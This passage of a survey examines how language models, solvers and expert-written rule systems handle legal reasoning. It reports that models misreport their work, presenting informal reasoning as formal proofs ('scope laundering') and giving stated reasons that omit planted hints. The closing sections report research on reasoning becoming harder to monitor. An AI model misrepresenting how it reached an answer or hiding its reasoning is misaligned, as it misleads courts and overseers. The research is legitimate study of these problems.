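Answering "open" every time would have scored 48%. The solver scored low partly because some code still did not work after three rounds of repair, and partly because it tended to answer "open". It called an open statement proven in 3.9% of examples, compared with 20.3% when Claude answered directly. But in 18.1% of examples with GPT-OSS-120B's translations, the solver answered "open" even though the clause proved the statement.

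The middle column has the highest score for three of the five models, but the scores do not come from the logic. The models often reported a proof or a contradiction when the solver, run on the same formal statements, left the question open. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding its invalid programs). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", meaning that the model reasons informally and presents the answer as the result of a formal proof. A court that wants a proof therefore has to run the solver itself and keep the output.

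The tenancy case has the same kind of gap. The tenant fell behind after losing a job, but that doesn't establish that the arrears "arose from hardship", as R2 requires. If the translation adds nothing, the solver leaves this condition open. If it adds the rule "arrears that follow a job loss arise from hardship", the solver proves the condition for the factory worker, but also for a tenant with large savings who lost a job and simply stopped paying. A human reader fills the gap with whatever assumption seems sensible in the particular case, usually without noticing, but a formal translation has to state the assumption, and the parties may be arguing about whether the law permits it.

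The missing assumption is not in the text, so more careful translation alone will not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues told the models to write down the assumptions they needed, and some models invented them. When translating a clause about returning documents, one model added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause does not contain.

When a question is left open, the researchers propose having the solver search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. In the January case, the program might report that the first condition of R2 depends on whether the job loss caused the arrears. That would be useful to a judge, but nobody has tested it with lawyers yet.

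### Translating once and reusing the result

If a language model translates the law anew for every case, somebody has to check each translation. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) have a language model translate a contract only once. Another model tests the translation with invented cases, and a legal engineer reviews it. After that, a small language model only selects the relevant clause and supplies the facts, and an ordinary program computes the result. If the parties amend a clause, the system translates that clause again and keeps the old version for earlier events.

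They tested this on four real commercial contracts with 400 simulated events, such as a delivery that needs a price. The system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, the best model working directly from the contract. Much of the difference came from one transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, on which the system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 46%. In 71% of their errors, the models working directly from the contracts used the wrong variable or condition, such as the rate for a different weight class. They hardly ever got the arithmetic wrong. The system's two errors came from the small language model, which chose the wrong clause once and left out a fact once.

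Sójka and Kowalczyk work for Delos AI, the company that sells the system. Their comparison also favours it, because people had reviewed its translation while the direct models worked without help. The comparison used billing rules, under which two careful accountants should arrive at the same freight charge, but two careful judges may disagree about the factory worker. The system does not support standards such as "reasonable care". If the translation is wrong, every later case repeats the error until somebody corrects it.

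Another vendor, Aethis, argues that a fixed program also has the advantage of not changing without notice. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on exceptions to exceptions in an invented law for spacecraft crews. Under this law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. On the other seven it failed all ten further attempts, typically refusing an experienced pilot who was under 60. When prompted to consider each exemption separately, it made four wrongful refusals instead of seven, but also made 20 wrongful approvals.

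By April, the model of the same name had improved and got 67 of the 68 cases right, so a court could not rely on an accuracy test from the month before. Aethis's own program got every case right in both months, but the company ran it on reference rules prepared for the benchmark. The perfect score therefore does not show that a language model can write those rules.

### Criminal cases argued by two agents

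*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies autoformalisation to Chinese criminal cases with a system called L4L (L4M in one version of the paper). Language models first help translate the criminal code into rules for Z3, an SMT solver. For each case, one model then reads the file as a prosecutor and another as defence counsel, and both list facts and relevant provisions. Z3 removes the provisions whose conditions are not met. If the statements contradict each other, Z3 identifies a smallest group of statements that cannot all be true, and the agents revise them, up to three times. Another model then writes the verdict.

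In one real case, a man with earlier drug convictions had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six other tablets for 1,000 yuan. Z3 checked the four penalty ranges from harshest to lightest and found that only the lightest, up to three years in prison, applied. The system proposed two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both sentences are within the range, and the logic does not establish which is better.

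L4L scored an F1 of 0.75 at finding the provisions that define the crime, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. On general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders and confessions, it scored 0.35, and the next best model scored 0.24. Its prison sentences differed from the courts' by 17.3 months on average. Claude 4 Sonnet on its own was closer, at 16.0 months, although L4L did best when the researchers supplied the correct provisions. Without the solver, L4L's average error rose to 25.3 months, slightly more than GPT-4o's on its own. Apparently, the two agents propose many provisions that do not apply, and the solver removes them.

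The follow-up system, LexGuard, uses GPT-5.2. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did modestly better than the same model working alone, scoring 0.79 against 0.76 on provisions that define the crime and 0.39 against 0.31 on general ones. The difference was larger for crimes that are easy to confuse, such as theft and fraud, where LexGuard found exactly the right provisions in 89% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 59%. LexGuard was still easy to mislead. Attacks using material that should not affect the outcome, such as invented authorities or an irrelevant expert opinion, succeeded 50% of the time against LexGuard and 56% against GPT-5.2.

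### Checking a machine-written encoding

LexGuard runs three tests on its machine-translated statutes before using them. The first checks that the rules are well formed. The second looks for rules that contradict each other, have no effect or apply too broadly. The third runs known cases to see whether they trigger the expected provisions. The mistranslated arrears rule would pass the first test and quite possibly the second. The third would catch it only if the known cases included a tenant who owed less than two months' rent.

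A round trip can help when there are no known cases. The system translates the formal version back into ordinary language and checks whether it agrees with the original. For the faulty rule, this might produce "if the arrears are at least 2", and the missing "months" would stand out. But a language model might instead add the word because such phrases usually include it, which would hide the mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a way to find which step of the round trip went wrong, so that the system repairs only that step.

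Comparing two independent translations can also reveal errors. In the tax experiment, accepting o3's answer only when two of its programs agreed reduced the wrong answers from 15 to 9, but it reduced the right ones from 75 to 65. In those nine cases, both programs gave the same wrong answer. A program can instead search for cases on which two encodings disagree, as Yadamsuren and colleagues did with two readings of the tax code. For the arrears rule, it might find the tenant who owes €400. A lawyer who cannot read code could then say at once which result is right.

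None of these checks determines whether the factory worker could reasonably have avoided the hardship. Somebody still has to decide that, even if R2 is translated accurately.

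## Systems in which expert-written rules put vague questions to a language model

One design hands that decision to a language model but keeps everything else in rules. Experts write the rules by hand and mark the conditions that need judgment. The program computes the other conditions, puts each marked one to the model as a separate question, and combines the answers. For R1 and R2 it would look like this:

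```
the landlord may end the lease                     (R1)
  if   the arrears are at least 2 months           compute from the accounts
  and  not [hardship exception]                    (R2)
         the arrears arose from hardship           ask the model
         and the hardship was unavoidable          ask the model
```

For the last line, the model would receive the tenant's account, a short summary of what courts held in cases such as Quarry and Cannery, and an instruction to answer yes or no. The program never prompts the model to say who should win. The Article 6 hybrid divides the work similarly but uses trained classifiers instead of a language model.

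### Split-Up

The idea is older than language models. Split-Up, an Australian system from 1995, predicts how a judge would divide a couple's property after a divorce. *Machina Pauliana* calls it the first neurosymbolic legal system. *Split Up*, a paper on the system, explains that rules determine which property the judge may distribute. The judge has discretion over the percentage split. Experts could name 94 relevant factors, but judges have some freedom in weighing them.

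The developers wanted neural networks, statistical models that learn numerical weights from examples, to learn from past cases how to weigh the factors. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000) report in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* that learning from 94 factors at once would take tens of thousands of cases, and the developers had 103. They therefore divided the task into 35 small steps. The top step predicts the husband's percentage from the couple's wealth and the spouses' relative contributions and future needs, and lower steps work out the contributions and needs. Experts supplied rules for 15 of the steps. The other 20 involved discretion, so the developers trained a network for each. They thought the method unsuitable for child custody because experts could not list all the factors that might matter.

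Many of the 103 judgments contradicted each other, which is expected when judges may weigh the same facts differently. The developers removed those that experts considered mistaken and admit that this was subjective. They also compared Split-Up with eight lawyers on three cases. They report that the system performed well in their evaluation, but that some of its results were far from the lawyers', probably because it had so few cases to learn from.

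In *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology*, Zeleznikow (2019) recalls that the *Daily Telegraph* asked in 1996 for Split-Up's assessment of the divorce of Prince Charles and Princess Diana. Zeleznikow warned the newspaper that the system was built for ordinary Australian divorces, but ran it anyway. It classified Diana as a single mother who had lost her job and suggested giving her 70% of the property. A system with a fixed list of factors treats an unusual case as the nearest ordinary one, and its answer looks no less confident.

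The division into steps made the system easier to maintain. By 2003 judges tended to treat domestic abuse as a negative contribution to the marriage, and the developers could change the steps this affected without rebuilding the rest. But each network still needed its own set of past cases, with values that people had extracted by hand from judgments. A language model can answer a question from a plain description without special training, so it doesn't need these cases or values.

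### A tree for incitement to hatred

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, by Oskar von Cossel, tests the newer form of the design on a German criminal offence. Rulemapping is a method for drawing a legal provision as a tree, so that lawyers can build one without writing code. The tree for incitement to hatred looks roughly like this:

```
the post is punishable if ALL of these hold:

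  attacking action, meaning ANY of
      it incites hatred
      it calls for violent or arbitrary measures

  it is suited to disturbing the public peace

  protected target, meaning ANY of
      a national, racial, religious or ethnic group
      a section of the population
      an individual, for belonging to one of these
```

Von Cossel analyses a post that calls Germans "potatoes" and says they should be wiped out. The post calls for violence, and Germans are a national group. But von Cossel, following a legal commentary, takes a post to be capable of disturbing the public peace only if its target faces a realistic threat of exclusion, which the majority population does not. The post therefore fails a required condition and is not punishable.

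In the experiment, the model answered every question in the tree, because a social media post contains nothing to compute. For each question it received a brief summary of the relevant case law and commentary. A legal researcher who had not specialised in this offence built the tree in about three hours and spent another four or five refining it on around 50 other posts.

Von Cossel compared the tree with two prompts on 868 German posts. One prompt asked only whether the post was punishable. The other gave the model the statute, the definitions and the tree's logical structure as text, with instructions to work through the elements in order. With this prompt, the model could still give a verdict that contradicted its findings on those elements. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

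| Model | Tree | Same structure as text | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

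Judging by the figures, about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. With the tree, Mistral Large found about 71 of them and wrongly flagged about 12 other posts. When given the same structure as text, it found about 55 and wrongly flagged about 57. Most of this difference would not show up in accuracy, since a program that cleared every post would be right about 91% of the time.

When prompted directly, the models tended to flag whatever was offensive. Most of them flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which is a crime under a different subsection and was outside the task. The tree prevented this because its questions covered only the elements of the relevant subsection. But it did not help every model. DeepSeek-V3 still flagged more innocent posts than punishable ones, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts.

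### How good the labels are

Two paid lay annotators supplied the answers that counted as correct. Von Cossel left out 132 posts on which they disagreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, who built the dataset, report in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) that the annotators agreed only slightly more than chance on the central question of whether a post incited hatred. They scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and one of them scored 0.00 when compared with a lawyer.

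The labels also follow a different legal standard from the tree. Zufall and colleagues applied the European Union's minimum rules, which do not cover hatred of refugees or foreigners in general, and left out the optional condition about public order. The models were told to apply German law, which requires a risk to the public peace and protects refugees as a section of the population. A model that applied German law correctly could be marked wrong on the post about potatoes and on a post inciting hatred of refugees, so some of the false alarms in the table may be correct under that law.

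The labeling method may also give an advantage to systems that break a question into smaller ones, because the researchers computed each label from the annotators' answers to a series of smaller questions. But breaking up the question seems to help people as well. In a preliminary test with German prosecutors, lay people who followed such a scheme agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors than lay people who only read the statute.

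A lawyer had labelled 102 of the posts, nine of them as punishable. GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine and raised five false alarms. Given the same structure as text, it found all nine but raised 22 false alarms. GPT-5 mini with the tree found none. The tree again had the advantage, but the best precision fell to 0.62, and with only nine punishable posts, a single post changes recall by 11 percentage points.

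Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method. The tests ran on proprietary software, though the outputs are public. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to flag everything offensive. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (September 2026), a study of German insult and defamation offences, still says that current systems only partly meet the thresholds of criminal law, but the research it cites for this claim is from 2023 and 2025.

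### Separate questions or a separate solver

The Rulemapping comparison changes two things at once. The language model answers the tree's questions one by one, and a program then combines the answers. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) gives some idea of how much each change contributes. It uses the American hearsay rule, which covers out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. If Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed a bank, his statement is hearsay when offered to prove the robbery, but not when offered to prove that Arthur speaks English.

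A language model decided whether each element of the definition was present in each of 95 short examples, and a solver combined the findings. The model also had to answer some questions in both directions, such as whether a statement was made in court and whether it was made out of court, so that it would not just confirm the first thing it looked for. With this method, o1 scored an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.71 when it answered directly after seeing a few examples. When o1 received the definitions but did all the steps in one answer, without a solver, it scored 0.84, which is more than half of the gain. The rest could come from the solver or from splitting the work into steps, because this test removed both.

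Some other models did worse with the full method than with a few examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.78 to 0.70 because it raised many false alarms, though it found every case of hearsay. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 also lost a few points. The paper reports a large gain for o3-mini, to 0.87, but the precision and recall it lists give a score of 0.80. These are all old models, and the definitions were written by computer scientists rather than lawyers.

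### Dutch insolvency law and retrieved judgments

Daan Boven, Gregor Behnke and David Graus published *Machina Pauliana* in October 2026 and used newer models. Under the Dutch provision they encoded, a trustee can undo a transaction if five elements are present:

- The transaction was a legal act.
- The debtor entered into it voluntarily.
- It harmed the creditors.
- The debtor knew or should have known that it would.
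- The other party knew or should have known too, if it gave something in return.

The law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, unless somebody rebuts the presumption.

An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped write the rules in Catala. A language model extracts the dates and basic facts, and three further prompts deal with voluntariness, harm and knowledge. For these three elements, the system can also retrieve earlier judgments from a collection of 846 that cite the relevant articles. Another model has labelled each judgment with the elements it rules on, so a question about harm retrieves only judgments that ruled on harm. The system then adds the decisions of other courts in the same dispute, since an appeal court may have overturned the retrieved judgment.

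The researchers tested this on ten decided cases. The table gives F1 scores for the findings with five retrieved judgments, then the number of correct verdicts with zero, five and ten retrieved judgments.

| Model | Voluntary | Harm | Knowledge | Verdicts right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7, 7, 6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 6, 6, 6 |

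Coin tosses would get at least seven of ten verdicts right about 17% of the time, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the system does better than chance. The study also did not test a model deciding the cases directly, so its results don't show whether the rules improved the verdicts. The cases were hard, however, because most came from a journal that publishes legally interesting judgments, and trustees usually settle routine disputes without going to court.

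The models performed by far the worst on the element of knowledge. Deciding it required eight yes-or-no answers, including whether the presumption applied and whether anyone had rebutted it, and at most 16% of the positive findings were correct. In the case where all three models wrongly found the debtor's knowledge unproven, the court had treated it as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it. A model can hardly infer this from a description of the facts, because it depends on what the parties argued.

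Mistral also wrongly stated in that case that the presumption applied because the 2005 transaction fell within a year of the 2009 bankruptcy. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the written explanation still relied on it. A judge who read only the explanation would have found a reason that played no part in the result.

Retrieval did not clearly improve the findings, but it gave readers court decisions to check. In one case, GPT-5.5 cited a judgment holding that a payment can be voluntary even if it fulfils a moral duty, though it had reached the same finding without that judgment. In another, it retrieved a decision that the court had also cited.

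A finding can cite a precedent and still be wrong. In that second case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite findings about harm. The debtor had passed money on to a third party. Gemini compared the case to the precedent and found that the payment took money away from the creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished the precedent because the payment corrected a bank's mistake, and the court agreed with that result. CATO distinguishes precedents in the same way, but it shows the judge both arguments, whereas someone using only Gemini would have seen only one.

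### How a wrong finding reaches the verdict

Suppose a claim succeeds only if five elements are present, as in the Dutch rule, and a model judges each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five findings are right is:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  about 0.77
```

To get all five right in 95% of cases, the model would need to be about 99% accurate on each. But a wrong finding does not always change the verdict:

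| What is true | What produces a wrong verdict | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| All five elements are present | The model misses at least one | 77% |
| One is absent | The model finds that one and also the other four | 96% |
| Two are absent | The model finds both and also the other three | 99.8% |

A rule with many required elements therefore errs mostly by rejecting valid claims. This fits the Rulemapping results, where most models wrongly flagged far fewer posts with the tree but missed more punishable ones. If a model is too reluctant to find just one of the required elements met, as GPT-5 mini may have been, the tree classifies almost every post as not punishable.

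Alternatives have the opposite effect. If a post both incites hatred and calls for violence, the model can miss one without changing the verdict. But if the post does neither, the model has two chances to raise a false alarm, and at 95% accuracy on each question it will do so in nearly 10% of such cases.

Exceptions complicate this further, because a missed exception helps the other side. A private tenant with three months' arrears who meets both conditions of R2 should keep the lease. If the model answers each question with 95% accuracy, the program applies the exception about 90% of the time, so about one such tenant in ten wrongly loses the lease. A tenant who meets only one of the conditions wrongly keeps it about 5% of the time. The tenant therefore faces a greater risk of a wrong decision than the landlord, even though the model is equally accurate on every question. In the January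 case the same errors might not matter, because the outcome may not depend on hardship.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A model that misreads the date on which the tenant heard about the factory closure may get several findings wrong as a result. However the errors are related, the chance that all five findings are right is between 75% and 95%. If errors tend to occur together, that chance is closer to 95%, but double errors are also more common, so the 99.8% in the table is too high.

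### What the rules control and what the model still decides

Because the rules are fixed, the program queries the language model about every required element, and the same findings always produce the same result. A lawyer can update one element without changing the rest, as with ANGELIC's trees. But the rules cannot correct a model that is too strict or too lenient on a question, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini erred in opposite directions.

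These systems also cannot cover a question that the experts left out. Von Cossel acknowledges that the design moves bias to an earlier stage, when someone builds the tree and selects the guidance.

A plain yes or no leaves no room for "unproven", though a tree could allow a third answer. *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) also discusses passing probabilities to the rules, but illustrates this only with toy examples. Suppose a model considers it 90% likely that the tenant's arrears arose from hardship and 60% likely that the hardship was unavoidable. Two yes answers would establish the exception, but multiplying the probabilities gives 54%, so a judge can see how close the case is. This works only if the model's percentages are reliable. With five elements at 80% each, the two methods disagree, because every answer is yes but the chance that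 all five are present is 33%. Courts usually assess elements one at a time, so it is not obvious that the 33% should decide the case.

Some questions do not suit a tree. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to the hearsay study, argues that the method needs rules that fully determine the outcome. When tested on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, the method scored an F1 of 0.15, against 0.98 for a model that was only shown a few examples. The method identified the symptoms correctly, but no rule could turn them into a diagnosis.

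Split-Up's developers faced a similar difficulty with the percentage split and trained neural networks to weigh the factors. A tree can isolate the hardship question in R2, but someone still has to weigh the year's warning against the lack of other work. The judge could do this, as in the two-sided display that Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed, while the program computes the rest.

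## What a rule trace shows and what a language model's stated reasons show

Suppose software helped a court decide the January case and the landlord won. The tenant will want to know why. People who sell or study such software often promise transparency, but the word covers at least four things, and a system can supply one of them without the others:

- Access to the system: the tenant's lawyer can read the rules or the model, or at least test it.
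- A record of the answer: the lawyer can see which rules, facts and documents went into this result.
- Legal reasons: there is an argument for the result that a lawyer would accept.
- A plain explanation: the tenant, who has no legal training, can understand what decided the case.

| | Rule-based system | Language model | Expert rules with questions to a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The encoding, if its owner releases it | Sometimes the model's numbers, which nobody can read as law | The rules, but not how the model answers |
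| Record | A full trace | The prompt, the documents and the answer, but not what connected them | A trace that ends at each question to the model |
| Legal reasons | The provisions applied, without an argument for that reading of them | Usually, in good legal form | Provisions from the rules, arguments from the model |
| Plain explanation | Only after somebody rewrites the trace | Yes, but it may not match what produced the answer | Yes, with the same risk |

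A system that translates law into logic also supplies a trace, but the trace shows reasoning from the machine's translation of the law. A classifier that adds up the weights of words gives no legal reasons, although almost all of its workings can be inspected. Anyone can look up how much the phrase "only large employer" counted, but no court would accept that number as a ground for eviction.

The most useful explanation for the tenant is probably a contrastive one, which shows why the case came out this way and not another. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) also lists selective explanations, which pick out the few points that matter, and describes explanations based on probabilities as less suitable for law, because courts deal with specific circumstances. A rule-based program can produce a contrastive explanation by changing one input and running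 again. If the encoding ranks R4 above R3, the second run would show that a tenant who owed five months' rent instead of seven could have stayed until April.

### Why a trace is faithful and what it leaves out

A rule-based program's trace is faithful by construction because it is a log of the steps that led to the conclusion. Anyone can check this by rerunning the program with only the rules and facts in the trace, which should give the same conclusion.

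The line "the hardship exception: not shown" records that the program tried every rule that could have established the exception, and none succeeded. If the encoding contained another hardship rule, perhaps for illness, a complete trace would have to list the attempt to apply that rule too. In defeasible logic, the trace would also have to list each opposing rule and how the program rebutted it.

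The guarantee covers only the log. A language model that rewrites the log as prose can add or drop a reason. For example, Mistral's explanation relied on a presumption that the Catala program had rejected. Models also sometimes report a solver's result that they did not compute.

A faithful trace can also record a bad rule. The encoder had to decide whether R2 limits R4. The trace of the January case would look just as orderly either way, and it would not show that anyone had made that choice.

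Traces can also run to hundreds of lines. Suppose the program computes the arrears from the accounts of a six-year lease. With one line for each month's rent, one for each payment and one for each new balance, the calculation takes 216 lines, while the legal dispute may concern only two other lines in the trace. Hiding the accounts behind "arrears: seven months" makes the trace readable, but the tenant cannot see that the program counted last May's rent payment as a repair charge. Whoever decides which lines to hide needs to know what the parties might dispute.

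The trace also does not show how its inputs were decided. "The hardship was unavoidable: no, entered by user" does not show whether the user read the tenant's letters or guessed. If a language model decides whether the hardship was unavoidable, the trace is still faithful about how the findings were combined, but it does not record the reasoning behind the most disputed finding.

### Networks that score well without learning the rules

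Statistical models have no such trace, so a court might settle for evidence that a model is nearly always right. Steging and colleagues tested whether high accuracy means a model has learned the rules. They generated cases from known rules, which let them check each condition separately.

Their main example is a fictional benefit that Trevor Bench-Capon used in a similar study in 1993. It pays the costs of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and a person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

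- The person has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The person is the patient's spouse.
- The person is not absent from the United Kingdom.
- The person has capital of no more than £3,000.
- The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

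Each case consisted of the 12 facts these conditions use and 52 irrelevant numbers. Steging and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The networks correctly classified about 99% of new cases of the same kind.

The researchers then built test sets in which five conditions always held, so the outcome depended on the remaining one. The simplest network was right 52% of the time when that condition was age and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was distance.

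This failure had not shown up in the ordinary cases, where ineligible people failed about four conditions on average. A network could therefore reject nearly all of them without using age or distance. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify almost 99% of cases correctly.

To fix this, Steging and colleagues changed the training cases so that each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. A network that ignored any condition could then no longer do well. The table gives the simplest network's accuracy.

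| Training cases | Ordinary test | Only age matters | Only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 redesigned | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 redesigned | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Redesigning the cases helped far more than collecting twenty times as many. The score on the ordinary test barely reflected this improvement, and with 2,400 cases it fell. The networks learned age and distance almost perfectly once the researchers removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, so neither condition was too hard to learn.

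An experiment with a real legal rule gave a similar result. Steging and colleagues used a formal version of two articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must pay for damage, with five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98–99% on ordinary tests. On a test of imputability, roughly whether the person is answerable for the act, they scored 91–94%, but always answering "must pay" would have scored 87.5%. The paper also reports that the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where imputability was missing. Its accuracy figures imply a lower error rate, between about half and three-quarters, but even that rate means the networks mostly ignored the condition.

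The repair would be hard to use on real judgments. It requires a complete list of the conditions and cases that each fail exactly one of them, and anyone who had the complete rules could encode them instead. The test is easier to apply there because it requires only the model's answers. For R2, a lawyer could write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the town had other jobs, and see whether the answer ever changes. The networks in this experiment were tiny and learned from lists of facts, so the results don't show that current language models have the same gaps.

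### Reasons that look right and reasons that matter

Unlike those networks, a language model can state its reasons. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how reasonable it looks to a reader, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look principled while concealing a biased or arbitrary pattern.

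Some researchers have tried to build faithfulness into the model by limiting what it can use. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) predicted which human rights an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights had invoked. Their program first selected the paragraphs of facts that mattered, then made its prediction from those alone. They compared its selections with the paragraphs the Court cited and, in 50 cases, with a lawyer's choices. Information from unselected paragraphs can still affect the prediction, because the program mixes information from all the paragraphs into each one before it selects any. The selection also does not show how the chosen paragraphs led to the prediction.

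*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that legal experts disagreed with the passages such methods picked out for outcomes at the same court. The methods may have picked the wrong passages, or they may have correctly identified passages that drove the classifier's answer but that no lawyer would rely on. In the second case, the implausible explanation is valuable because it exposes a bad model.

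### Testing a language model's stated reasons

A common test of written reasoning is to plant a hint, such as a note in the tenancy file that a senior judge expects the landlord to win. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but its reasoning discusses only the year's warning, the stated reasons are incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in tests published in 2025 by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind L4L), reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

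Another test is to alter a model's written reasoning steps and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the steps short, inserting mistakes or rewording them. If the answer stays the same however the steps are changed, it probably did not depend on them. *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though that comparison tested only one type of hint.

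*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. At other times, a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. A court can therefore probably trust the written steps of a long tax calculation more than a paragraph on whether a tenant acted reasonably.

There is also evidence that a language model's stated reasons contain information about what drives its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. However, even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

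In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open-weight models the facts of human-rights cases and asked whether Article 8, which protects private life, had been violated. They then asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture, on the same facts. The verdict changed in 31–59% of cases, depending on the model, while rewording the question alone changed it in 14–23%. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state may have violated neither article. But in a similar test on confidentiality agreements, the models changed their verdict in only 50–67% of the twelve cases where the correct answers differed.

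Across all the tests, the models named the correct authority in 67–100% of answers, as the prompt required. A named article is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. But the experiment cannot distinguish unfaithful reasons from ignorance, because a model that misunderstood Article 3 might also give the same verdict twice. Most comparisons used only 30 cases, and the models were much smaller than the best current ones.

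Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of a cited American precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed which legal holding the models chose as correct in at most 22% of cases. That result is less worrying, because the surrounding text may have contained everything needed to choose, and a careful lawyer might not have changed the answer either.

### Models that need fewer written steps

Companies that run closed models may not release the written steps at all. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model generated on average about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI billed for these tokens but did not return them. Its interface can return a short summary instead, but this was empty in 7–50% of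 cases. The researchers could grade only the final assessment, and they warn that the reasons it states may not be what produced the decision.

A model's written reasoning steps are becoming less informative, even when all of them are available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening; for example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The full report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

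An early sign came in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Stack that AISI had found the model could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning and had more control over what its reasoning contained. Its raw reasoning was also more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Narayan thought it was too early to say whether future models would follow the same pattern.

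OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their internal design. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what its written steps contain. The paper calls its measures imperfect, but concludes that written reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor models as they become more capable.

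A language model that can answer the hardship question without writing out any reasoning can still write reasons for its answer when asked. Those reasons may be legally sound but have played no part in producing the answer.

### The comparison with judges

Judges' published reasons may not be their real ones either. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it seems to have influenced some of them. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden reasoning to the Court's undisclosed deliberations. An appeal court checks whether a judge's stated reasons are correct in law and support the result, without investigating what went through the judge's mind. One could treat a language model's draft in the same way.

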